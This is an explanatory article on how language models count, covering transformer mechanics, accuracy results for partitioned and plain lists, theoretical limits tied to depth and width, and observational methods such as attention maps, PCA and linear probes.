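# Observational and causal mediation analysis of how language models count

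## What does it mean to explain a model's counting by its parts?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Its developers do not program it to count. If it counts, it uses a procedure that arose in training and is stored somewhere in its billions of numerical weights. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out such procedures. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

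Counting makes a small test case for this kind of work. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, asked why models do better on long lists when they first count short stretches and then add up, and looked for the answer inside the models. They combined two methods. In observational analysis, researchers record a model's internal states during an ordinary run. In causal mediation analysis, they change one of those states and measure how the answer changes. One of their example lists has fourteen apples:

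> apple, apple, apple, apple, apple | apple, apple, apple | apple, apple, apple, apple, apple, apple

The bars divide the list into three partitions. The model's instructions are to count each partition, write each count after a label, and then give the sum. A correct response is "part1: 5, part2: 3, part3: 6" followed by 14. These written steps explain the 14 only if the network obtained the 5 from the first partition and the 14 from the three written numbers, and the text alone doesn't show whether it did.

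### From a list of apples to a probability

The models in these studies are decoder-only transformers, a common design for systems that generate text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The main model of the 2026 study belongs to the open-weight family Qwen2.5. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Qwen2.5 joins a space to the word after it, so "apple" and the space before it make one token. Each comma and each bar is also one token, so the list is 27 tokens long.

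The model turns every token into a vector, a row of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model Hasani and colleagues examined most closely, each vector has 3,584 numbers, according to the configuration listed in *Reviser* (2026). The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers for this model, each with 28 attention heads. Every layer reads the vector at each position and adds something to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

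Two kinds of part do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP block transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the arithmetic. The state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h}\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}\left(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}\right) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\left(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}\right)$$

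where $x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}$ is the stream once the heads of that layer have added their output. A single head computes a weighted sum over the positions it can read:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h} = \sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1}\, W_{OV}^{l,h}$$

The attention weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive and add up to one, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. So the vector at the third apple may encode "three so far", but it cannot reflect the fourth.

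Counting is harder than it looks because a head's attention weights add up to one. If a head spread its attention evenly over five apples with identical vectors, its output would be the same as for three. To tell five from three, the network has to use something else. It could use the positions of the tokens, the share of attention that falls on other tokens, or differences that earlier layers have already created between the third apple's vector and the fifth's.

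After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary (Qwen2.5 has 151,643 ordinary tokens). A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If "5" scores far higher than every other token, the model will almost always write 5.

Because the parts' outputs are added together, Ferrando and colleagues can split the final score into a contribution from each head, each MLP block and the original token. This makes it reasonable to explain an answer by its parts. But the split covers only direct contributions. A head in layer 15 might copy a count to a place where a head in layer 22 uses it. The layer 15 head's direct contribution could then be close to zero even though the answer depends on it completely.

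### What the written steps change

The model writes one token at a time, appending each token to the input before it runs again. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) describes this loop formally. Once the model has written "5" after "part1:", the "5" is an input token, just as each "apple" is. It has its own vector, which heads at every later position can read. Text like this, which a model produces on the way to an answer, is called a chain of thought.

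The loop matters for counting because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, argue that a transformer can update an internal counter only as the state passes from one layer to the next, which limits it to a fixed number of counting steps. When the model writes an intermediate count, it converts the counter into text. The next run turns that text back into a vector at the first layer, so the count can pass through all the layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes the gain more generally, with $T$ written steps raising the limit on how many operations can follow one another from the number of layers to $T$. This result concerns what some transformer could do, and a particular trained model may fall well short of it.

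Hasani and colleagues borrow the names System-1 and System-2 from the psychology of fast and deliberate thinking. System-1 is single-pass counting, where the model gives the total at once, and System-2 is stepwise counting, where it writes a count for each partition and then the total.

Dai and Fan (2026) observe in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* that when all the items are identical, nothing ties a note written partway through to the item where the model wrote it. On their account, writing a value down helps only if the text offers a landmark to attach it to. The bars and the labels "part1", "part2" and "part3" could serve as landmarks, which may be why most of the models in the 2026 study needed both the partitions and the written steps before their accuracy on long lists clearly improved.

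A sensible-looking chain of thought also does not prove that the model used it. According to *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), the steps may be incorrect, they may misrepresent the computation that produced them, or later computation may ignore them. A model could write 5, 3 and 6 but still compute 14 directly from the apples instead of adding those numbers. One crude check is to change "part2: 3" to "part2: 4" before the model continues. A model that adds up its written steps should then answer 15.

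Tokenization complicates the last step. A table in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that Qwen2.5 writes one token per digit, so 14 takes two tokens, "1" and then "4", whereas Llama-3 has a single token for a two-digit number. Every total from 10 to 19 begins with "1", so in Qwen2.5 only the second token distinguishes 14 from 13. An experimenter who measures "the probability of the right total" therefore has to specify which token she means.

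### What the explanation has to name

An explanation of the example has to identify where the network holds each partial count, which component moves it to the place where the model writes it, and where the network computes the sum. Each location is a token position and a layer, and there are many candidates. Even this short list, without the instructions or the answer, has 27 positions. With 28 layers and 3,584 numbers at each position and layer, that comes to about 2.7 million numbers. The model also has 784 attention heads.

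Hasani and colleagues propose that a count builds up from apple to apple as the model reads the second partition, so that by the end the vectors at the last apple and the last comma encode the number 3. This 3 is a latent count, which is a number encoded in an activation (the numerical state of some component during one run), whether or not the model ever writes it. In their account, after the model has written "part2:", attention heads in the middle-to-late layers copy the 3 to the current position, and the model writes it. For the final answer, heads read mainly from the written steps and hardly from the apples, and the network combines 5, 3 and 6 into 14.

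Each stage of this route has an alternative explanation. In an earlier study, *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, an overlapping team (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a model sums information from all the items when it answers or reads out a count it has already made. If it sums when it answers, no single apple has to hold the count of three, and there is no finished count for an attention head to copy. The transfer, if there is one, might run through one head or through several that can stand in for each other. The model might also compute the total from the list without using the steps it writes.

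To decide between such accounts, the 2025 study uses three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence is what the model answers, such as whether the total rises to 15 when the second partition has a fourth apple. Observational evidence is what researchers record during a run without intervening, such as which apples the model's heads attend to when it is about to write the second partial count. Causal evidence is what changes when researchers intervene, such as whether the model still writes 3 after they erase the vector at the eighth apple, the last in the second partition.

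Behavioural tests, recordings of a model's internal states, and interventions on those states cannot replace one another. *RepProbe* (2026), a study of models that count repeated actions in videos, shows that a wrong answer alone does not reveal whether the count is missing inside the model or is lost before the output. Recording the internal states narrows that down, but the network may never use the number a researcher finds there. In six open-weight models, Dai and Fan could read the count from the state at the last token of the prompt, but when they altered the readable quantity at that token, the answer stayed the same in nearly every case. Only an intervention could have revealed this. But interventions can push the network into states that it would never reach by itself, which is a reason to record it undisturbed as well.

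### Why apples

Counting is appealing to study partly because the task is so simple. Dai and Fan point out that a model can count without knowing any facts about the world, and that each item raises the total by one, though the total doesn't appear in the list. The model therefore cannot look up the answer there.

The experimenter knows the correct count at every position, which makes rival hypotheses easy to separate. At the third apple of the second partition, a counter that restarts at each bar would be at three, while one that continues across bars would be at eight. One accurate measurement of the model's count at that token could distinguish them. Few tasks allow this. When a model summarises a news story, for example, there is no agreed value for what the network should hold after the fortieth word.

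Difficulty also varies with the length of the list, which an experimenter can increase one item at a time. Inputs that differ in only one respect are easy to write. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares ten apples with nine apples and a banana, two lists with the same number of tokens. Hasani and colleagues draw their items from sixteen nouns, from "apple" to "frog", so a pattern that remains after averaging is unlikely to be a quirk of one word. When partitions have fewer than ten items, each partial count is a single digit, and so a single token even in Qwen2.5.

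Hasani and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that they used synthetic lists of repeated nouns instead of natural text, and that their method requires some prior idea of how many items the model can count reliably. Hardly anyone needs a model to count lists of repeated nouns. Someone might want to count the complaints in a long e-mail thread, where they differ in wording and length and no bar separates them. The model would first have to recognise what makes one complaint.

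Even among artificial lists, Dai and Fan found that changing the symbol or delimiter could change severalfold the length up to which a model counts correctly. A mechanism that researchers find with commas and bars may therefore be partly specific to those symbols. Some work has moved to less contrived tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), the model has to write, for instance, a ten-word sentence that ends in "telescope", with no list in the prompt to count.

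## How well do language models count, and where do they fail?

On plain lists of 41 to 50 identical words, Qwen2.5-7B almost never gives the right total. When Hasani and colleagues split such lists into partitions and told the model to write down the partial counts, it was right about a quarter of the time. On lists of 11 to 20 words, the same change raised its accuracy from 38% to 95%. The internal explanation has to account for these differences, which vary a good deal between models.

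### Two kinds of list, two ways of answering

The experiment had four conditions, because the list was either plain, with only commas, or partitioned with bars, and the model either gave just the total (single-pass counting) or wrote steps first. For the plain list, the prompt for written steps added only the sentence "Let's count step by step." For the partitioned list, it required the labelled format of the apple example. In the partitioned condition without steps, the model still had instructions to count each partition and add the counts, but could output only the total.

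The three open-weight models counted lists of 11 to 50 items in partitions of six to nine. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro were nearly perfect below 50 items, so Hasani and colleagues gave them 51 to 100 items in partitions of 15 to 25. The table shows the shortest and longest lists for each model. Each cell gives the share of totals that were exactly right, followed in brackets by the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's total and the true one.

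| Model and list length | Plain, no steps | Plain, steps | Partitioned, no steps | Partitioned, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 11–20 | 0.38 (0.88) | 0.45 (0.72) | 0.20 (3.56) | 0.95 (0.07) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 41–50 | 0.00 (10.50) | 0.00 (9.68) | 0.01 (6.35) | 0.24 (2.18) |
| Llama3-8B, 11–20 | 0.80 (0.20) | 0.29 (0.74) | 0.08 (6.62) | 0.84 (0.30) |
| Llama3-8B, 41–50 | 0.00 (11.92) | 0.00 (11.44) | 0.01 (6.62) | 0.26 (2.20) |
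| Gemma3-27B, 11–20 | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.30 (2.10) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Gemma3-27B, 41–50 | 0.00 (4.90) | 0.00 (4.70) | 0.17 (12.67) | 0.50 (2.25) |
| GPT-4o, 51–60 | 0.70 (0.36) | 0.58 (1.10) | 0.37 (1.04) | 0.96 (0.04) |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 | 0.24 (4.26) | 0.26 (3.64) | 0.11 (3.03) | 0.86 (0.18) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, 51–60 | 0.52 (0.60) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.82 (0.25) | 0.97 (0.10) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, 91–100 | 0.20 (2.70) | 0.60 (1.30) | 0.79 (0.10) | 0.91 (0.07) |

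On the longest lists, all five models score highest when the list is partitioned and they use written steps. Written steps on an unpartitioned list usually make little difference, but on short lists they lower Llama3-8B's score from 0.80 to 0.29. Partitioning without written steps usually lowers scores.

Hasani and colleagues conclude that neither the partitions nor the steps are enough alone. That fits four of the models, but not Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose accuracy on its longest lists rises from 0.20 to 0.60 with steps alone and to 0.79 with partitions alone. However, "no steps" is hard to interpret for a model like this. Dai and Fan point out that outsiders cannot see how companies account for the reasoning tokens of the models they serve, so a model that gives only a total may still have reasoned first, out of their view.

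The size and pattern of the errors also change as lists get longer. On short plain lists, Llama3-8B is wrong a fifth of the time with a mean error of 0.20, so its wrong totals miss by about one. At 41 to 50 items, it misses by almost twelve. Qwen2.5-7B becomes less confident once a plain list passes ten items, and its answers shift towards familiar numbers. It often answers 15 for 16 and 25 for 24, and typically 20 for 21 or 22.

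There are two reasons for caution about the comparison. The Gemma3-27B accuracies are nearly all multiples of 0.05, which suggests that they rest on few lists. And the two prompts for written steps give unequal help, since only the partitioned one tells the model what to write. Hasani and colleagues don't report a condition in which the model had to divide a plain list into groups by itself, so the figures cannot separate the effect of the bars from the effect of the detailed format. (In practice, a program that puts a bar after every six to nine items has already done the counting.)

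### Which step goes wrong

When a model writes its partial counts, an experimenter can see whether it miscounted a partition or added incorrectly. Hasani and colleagues scored the two steps separately, marking the addition correct if the total followed from the counts the model wrote, even if those counts were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B got the partition counts right in 53% of cases and the addition right in 86%. The gap was wider for Llama3-8B, at 48% and 96%. GPT-4o always added correctly, so all its failures came from the partition counts, which were right in 89% of cases.

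Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy of 24% on lists of 41 to 50 items is a little surprising, because no partition is larger than the model should be able to handle. If it gets 95% of totals right with two or three partitions, it must be counting each one correctly about 98% of the time. The longer lists have between five and eight partitions of the same size, so at the same error rate the model should count them all correctly in more than 80% of lists. Mistakes in the addition explain some of the shortfall, though probably not most of it. Either the model counts a seven-item partition less well when more partitions surround it, or it loses track of which partition it should be counting. For Qwen2.5-7B, the partitions don't seem to be entirely independent, although Hasani and colleagues describe them as independent sub-problems.

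Models fail in a different way on partitioned lists without written steps. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 13% of the wrong totals from Qwen2.5-7B and 43.6% of those from Llama3-8B equal the size of the largest partition. For partitions of 5, 3 and 6, that total would be 6. Hasani and colleagues connect this with their earlier finding that some models report the highest count they have reached anywhere in the text. If the count restarts at every bar, the highest count is the size of the largest partition.

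This can only be a partial explanation. A model that answered with the size of the largest partition for a list of 41 to 50 items would be wrong by at least 32, but Llama3-8B's mean error there is 6.62, so at most about a fifth of its answers can be of this type. The same calculation for GPT-4o at 51 to 60 items gives a maximum of about 4%. These models seem to estimate the total roughly even when they have no written counts to add.

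### Separators and mathematical training

Hasani and colleagues also tried two other layouts with Qwen2.5-7B. One labelled the partitions in the list itself ("part1: apple, apple"), and the other used spaces between items and slashes between partitions. With written steps, the labelled layout gave 1.00 on the shortest lists and 0.32 on the longest, a little better than bars. The layout with spaces and slashes gave 0.74 and 0.24. Partitions with steps remained the best condition in both layouts, so the effect doesn't depend on the bar. The layout still matters, perhaps because labels make it easier to match a written count to its partition, or because commas help the model count. The experiment changes several things at once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

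Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics-tuned relative of the same size, is an exception. On partitioned lists, it scores 0.97, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.75 across the four length ranges without written steps, and 1.00, 0.77, 0.75 and 0.52 with them, so the steps lower its accuracy from 21 items upward. It still needs the bars that partition the list, because its accuracy on plain lists of more than 30 items is about 0.04. Hasani and colleagues suggest that the tuning taught it to combine partial counts internally. But DeepSeekMath-7B, also trained on mathematics, behaves like the general-purpose models, scoring 0.01 on the longest partitioned lists without steps and 0.19 with them.

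The exception matters for the mechanism. A network of this size can apparently get from the partitions to the total without the written numbers.

### How far models could count in 2026

The models in the central study are old by the standards of 2026, and a newer measurement covers far more of them. In May 2026, Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, introduced Stable Counting Capacity, the longest range of lengths over which a model can count repeated symbols reliably. They showed each model 16 lists with lengths drawn at random from between $0.8L$ and $1.2L$, starting from $L = 32$, and computed the normalised error

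$$\mathrm{nMAE}(L) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\frac{|\hat{x}_k - x_k|}{L}$$

where $x_k$ is the true count and $\hat{x}_k$ the model's answer. If the error was below 0.05, they moved on to longer lists. If not, they searched between the last length that passed and the first that failed. At $L = 100$, then, a model could pass with an average error of just under five items.

In their stricter later version, Dai and Fan ask for every length in turn, starting at one, and accept only exact answers. They now define counting capacity as the length beyond which the model is wrong more often than right. They tested 205 models without tools, and every model whose limit they could determine eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on.

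Progress has been slow and uneven. The median capacity was 35 items for the four models from 2023, 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026, while the median context window (the amount of text a model can take in) grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Newer models are often worse than their predecessors. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618 items, Opus 4.7 158 and Opus 5 179. GPT-5.4 reached 208 and GPT-5.6 Sol 94. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median change in capacity of zero. This agrees with the central study, where written steps had a weak effect on plain lists.

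The two studies agree fairly well on small models but not on large ones. Dai and Fan report capacities of 12 items for Qwen2.5-7B and 21 for Llama-3.1-8B. They list GPT-4o at 50, but in the central study it was still right more often than not at 71 to 80 items. The difference is reversed for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which they list at 119 but which was right only about half the time at 51 to 70 items in the central study when it wrote no steps. The studies used different prompts, and one used the letter "a" while the other used nouns, so a figure like "GPT-4o can count to 50" applies to a particular prompt and symbol. Dai and Fan also warn that two scans of one model can differ by 20 to 30%.

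Accuracy falls abruptly, typically from above 0.8 to below 0.2 over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity. In the first version of the study, models that had lost count often jumped to numbers such as 500 or 1000. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was right in 49 of 56 answers, so the model had dropped a hundred but kept the units digit correct. It made the same error when it had to answer in words, which rules out a slip in writing the final number but not one in the reasoning before it.

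Counting in pictures is harder still, at least for some models. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) estimates a counting range for dots in images of about 6 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro has a wide margin of error. In Dai and Fan's text test, the same three models reach 21, 352 and 518, respectively. The two tests use different measures, but Qwen3-VL-8B is the weakest of the three with both letters and dots.

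### Does depth set the ceiling?

Hasani and colleagues attribute the limit on single-pass counting to depth, the number of layers in a model, and argue that counting more items requires more layers. Zhang and colleagues' argument about fixed depth gives this some support. So does the 2025 study, in which Hasani and colleagues found that lower layers encode small counts and higher layers encode larger ones.

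The behavioural evidence is thinner. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, Llama3-8B has 32 and Gemma3-27B has 62. On plain lists of 21 to 30 items without steps, their accuracies are 0.13, 0.49 and 0.70, so accuracy rises with the number of layers. But the models also come from different companies and differ in training data, tokenizer and number of parameters, and any other property that increases in the same order would fit as well. The gains are also oddly out of proportion to the added layers. On lists of 11 to 20 items, accuracy rises by 0.42 with the first four extra layers and by only 0.20 with the next thirty. At 41 to 50 items, all three models score zero.

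Comparisons between more closely related models are more informative, and they don't favour depth as the only cause. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets 0.95 on plain lists of 11 to 20 items, where Qwen2.5-7B gets 0.38. The two models are the same size, so the likely cause is training. In Dai and Fan's catalogue, Llama-3.1-70B has a capacity of 16, lower than the 21 of the much smaller and shallower Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.3-70B, which is the same size as Llama-3.1-70B, reaches 27. Capacity does correlate with total parameters (0.69 over 103 models), but larger models also tend to be deeper and wider and to have had more training, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

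In theory, a transformer doesn't need many layers to count. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained single-layer networks to report how often each token occurs in a sequence, and identified two methods. In relation-based counting, the attention head compares tokens with one another. It treats copies of "apple" differently from other tokens, so the share of attention left for a special token at the start of the sequence depends on the number of copies. A single hidden neuron can turn that share into a count. In inventory-based counting, the MLP block uses a separate neuron for each token in the alphabet to read off the amount of that token. Trained networks were almost perfectly accurate when their vectors and MLP blocks were large enough, and two-layer networks behaved similarly. But the sequences had only ten tokens, and the proofs assume infinitely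 precise arithmetic.

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, relate the difficulty of counting to the embedding dimension $d$ (the length of each token's vector) and the vocabulary size $m$. If $d \ge m$, every token can have its own direction. One attention head can then compute a histogram of the text, and a single layer is enough for a list of any length. If $m$ is larger than $d$, the directions overlap and the counts interfere with one another.

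One layer can avoid the overlap if the last token attends only to copies of itself. With $c$ copies, each receives a weight of $1/c$, and the MLP block has to convert $1/c$ back into $c$. This gets harder as the list grows because the weights for consecutive counts get closer together. The weights for 4 and 5 copies differ by 0.05, while those for 49 and 50 differ by 0.0004. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the MLP block must widen in proportion to the length of the text. Limited width, rather than limited depth, could therefore cap how high a model can count.

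They also give a bound for networks of any depth. For some list of $N+1$ tokens, the error is at least

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(HK_1K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads in each, $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how strongly the attention and MLP blocks can amplify a difference, and $R$ limits the size of the token vectors. For a fixed $d$, a larger vocabulary shrinks the fraction and raises the guaranteed error. More layers normally enlarge it, so depth can help here as well.

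The bound doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-7B fails on a list of fifty apples. The model has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens and 3,584 dimensions, so $m^{1/d}-1$ is about 0.0033. The fraction is then about 300 times $(HK_1K_2)^L R$, with $H = 28$ heads and $L = 28$ layers. Unless the network's weights are tiny, the bound is far below zero and predicts nothing. The proof also relies on a difficulty that doesn't arise in a list of apples and commas. Its hard lists repeat one token $N$ times and end with either the same token or one with a nearly identical vector, and the network has to tell the two apart.

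Dimension and vocabulary matter more for mixed text. When Yehudai and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, the error grew with vocabulary size, but more slowly in networks with longer vectors. Extra layers and heads delayed the failure but didn't prevent it. They also tested four released models of two to four billion parameters. All four did worse on longer lists, but training again made a large difference. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini, which had much more code, mathematics or synthetic logic in their training, did far better than Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B.

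A proper test of the depth account would train models that differ only in their number of layers, then test them on increasingly long lists of identical items. None of these studies does that with a large language model. In the first version of their study, Dai and Fan listed finite numerical precision, the way models encode position and the lack of recurrence among the possible causes, and left the question open. Depth remains a reasonable explanation if a model counts items one at a time, layer by layer, but accuracy figures alone cannot show whether it does.

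## What can be learned by watching the model without changing it?

The easiest way to learn more than accuracy figures show is to run the model as usual and save its intermediate results. A single run of Qwen2.5-7B produces an attention weight for each head and pair of positions, and a vector for each position and layer. Studies of how models count analyse these records with attention maps, geometric comparisons of the vectors, linear probes and the logit lens.

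### Where the attention goes

To set the weight $a_{i,j}$ that position $i$ gives to position $j$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the state at $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ from the state at $j$. Softmax then turns the matches between queries and keys into weights:

$$a_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(s_{i,k})},\qquad s_{i,j}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, which is 128 in Qwen2.5-7B. If the last apple scores 3 points higher than each of 26 other tokens, it gets a weight of 0.44, and every other token gets about 0.02. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the same 3-point lead over every other token would give it a weight of 0.09. A small weight in a long prompt can therefore reflect the same difference in scores as a large weight in a short prompt.

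In the 2026 study, Hasani and colleagues recorded these weights while Qwen2.5-7B counted a list with partitions of three, four and six items. For the partial count "part2: 4", attention peaked on the last item and the last comma of the second partition and was much weaker on the partition's earlier items. For the final answer, the colon and the space before the number attended strongly to all the written partial counts and only weakly to the original list. Both patterns were strongest in layers 19 to 23.

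The last comma in a partition comes before the last item, because a bar follows the final apple. That comma can still be informative, since a comma means that another item is coming, so three commas already imply four items.

Which token the attention comes from also matters, because the model predicts the 4 from the vector at the token before it. Attention from the 4 itself comes too late to affect that prediction. In their main text, Hasani and colleagues describe the weights as those of the generated number, but in their appendix they locate the strongest attention at the token immediately before it.

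Across item types and partition sizes, the heads that attend most to the ends of partitions are in layers 21 to 23. Head 13 of layer 22 stands out, and it is also among the heads that the study later blocks to see whether the answers depend on them. In an 8B Llama model the corresponding attention peaks in layers 13 to 18, around the middle of the network, and in Gemma3-4B it peaks in layers 21 to 23. (This is a smaller Gemma than the 27B model in the accuracy table.)

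Hasani and colleagues chose these layer ranges because attention to the last item and comma was highest there, so maps of those layers predictably show such attention. But the choice did not ensure that three differently built models would show the same pattern. Their layer-by-layer averages for the partial counts also cover only the counts that the model wrote correctly. Maps of the incorrect counts could have shown whether attention lands on the wrong partition when the model fails.

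An attention weight shows where a head takes its input from, but not what the head copies or whether later layers use it. If the head's matrix $W_{OV}$ shrinks a vector to almost nothing, even a weight of 0.9 has little effect. By layer 22, the vector at the last apple also contains information that earlier layers copied there from other tokens, so the first apple can still matter even if the head attends to it only weakly.

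Venkatesh gives an example of attention without influence. Qwen2.5-3B had to count the apples in a list of nine apples and a banana. In 10 of its 36 layers, the banana received more than 1.5 times the attention of an average apple, but the model still answered 10 instead of 9.

The same experiment shows that averaging over heads can hide one that behaves differently. In layer 28, head 11 gave the banana 5.9 times as much attention as an apple, but averaged over the layer's heads, the banana received only 0.36 times as much. The average alone would suggest that the layer largely ignores the banana. Hasani and colleagues averaged their token-by-token maps over all 28 heads of each layer, so a single specialised head could be almost invisible in them. If one head gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the other 27 give it 0.01, the average is 0.04. Their separate map of individual heads is more informative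 for this reason.

Attention records can still provide evidence against a hypothesis, such as the idea that models miscount because their attention collapses onto a few of the identical words. Venkatesh measured how evenly attention spread over a ten-word list, using entropy, which has a maximum of 2.30 for ten positions. Entropy was between 2.05 and 2.17 in the three models that miscounted ten apples, and 2.04 and 2.13 in the two that counted them correctly. A collapse affecting more than a few heads would have produced a clear difference between the two groups.

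### How the counts are arranged

Attention maps show which tokens a count could pass through, but researchers have to compare the vectors at those tokens to find out whether they differ by count. In their 2025 study, Hasani and colleagues did this in two ways for lists of one to nine items.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first two directions can serve as the axes of a two-dimensional plot. Hasani and colleagues averaged the vectors at each list position over different kinds of item and plotted the averages. If the points for different positions lie apart, position accounts for much of the variation between the vectors.

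Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

This comparison used vectors from lists of different items, such as the vector for the third apple with those for the third and fourth peaches. If the vectors encoded only the words, the third apple would be no closer to the third peach than to the fourth. In layer 22, vectors for items at the same position were the most similar. The plot's scale runs from about 0.55 to 0.85, so even vectors for different positions had a lot in common.

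Small counts separate in early layers, and larger ones separate only in deeper layers. The larger counts also lie closer together, so 8 and 9 are harder to tell apart than 1 and 2. Hasani and colleagues compare this to a logarithmic scale. Their supplement has plots for all 28 layers, with items and commas shown separately.

This geometry fits the behavioural results, because a model should make more mistakes where neighbouring counts have similar vectors. But the PCA plots are weaker evidence than they look. Averaging over the kinds of item leaves list position as the main thing that varies, so PCA will tend to put it on the leading axes. A plot of two components also cannot show a difference that lies mostly along a third, so large counts that overlap in an early layer's plot may still be distinct in that layer.

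### Reading a number with a linear probe

With a linear probe, researchers look for the count directly. For each list they record the vector $x_k$ at a chosen token and layer, together with the true count $y_k$. They then look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w\cdot x_k+b$ comes close to $y_k$. Most counting studies use ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_k (y_k-b-w\cdot x_k)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

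As *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) explains in a study of chemistry models, the first term measures the squared prediction error and the second penalises large coefficients. The penalty matters because a probe often has far more coefficients than examples. Venkatesh fitted probes to 13 prompts, which repeated a word 3 to 15 times, but a vector in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. Without the penalty, a probe could fit all 13 counts perfectly by chance.

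The probe therefore has to predict counts for lists that played no part in fitting it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) also chooses $\lambda$ using the training data alone, so that the test data cannot influence the probe. The usual score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_k (y_k-\hat{y}_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average count. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score near 0 means that the probe does no better than guessing the average.

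Venkatesh left out one prompt at a time and predicted its count from the other twelve. In Llama-3.2-1B, $R^2$ was above 0.99 from the first layer after the embeddings. At the embeddings it was −0.17, the same as guessing the average of the other twelve counts, because the prompts all end with the same token and no attention head has yet copied anything to it.

A high $R^2$ can be misleading when the task requires an exact number. For counts from 3 to 15, an $R^2$ of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4 items, so rounding usually gives the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, Venkatesh's probes peaked at 0.985 in the early-to-middle layers and fell to 0.84 in the last layer. At 0.84, the typical error is 1.5 items, so the probe still recovers the rough size of the list but usually not the exact count.

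The early peak is also hard to reconcile with the geometric result that larger counts become distinct only in deep layers. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Venkatesh read the last token of the prompt and Hasani and colleagues looked at the items. But *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) used vectors averaged over the items and also found no slow build-up. In Qwen3-8B, $R^2$ was already 0.977 at layer 0 and stayed between 0.992 and 0.997 at the other layers listed. A count may be readable well before the layers where it explains much of the difference between the vectors.

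In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) used more data for their probes, 520 lists of 3 to 15 different common words. They divided the lists into five parts and tested each part with a probe fitted to the other four. At the last layer, the probe's rounded prediction was correct for 92 to 98% of lists in all seven models. The model itself gave the wrong answer for many of these lists. When the counts were randomly shuffled, the probe's accuracy fell to about 7%, chance level for thirteen possible answers.

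A probe fitted only to lists of up to ten words failed completely on longer ones. Its average prediction for lists of 11 to 15 words stayed near 9.9 at every layer. When a probe was fitted to every length except one, it got more than 70% right for each omitted length from 11 to 14. So whatever the probe picks up varies smoothly with the count within the fitted range, but doesn't continue in a straight line beyond it.

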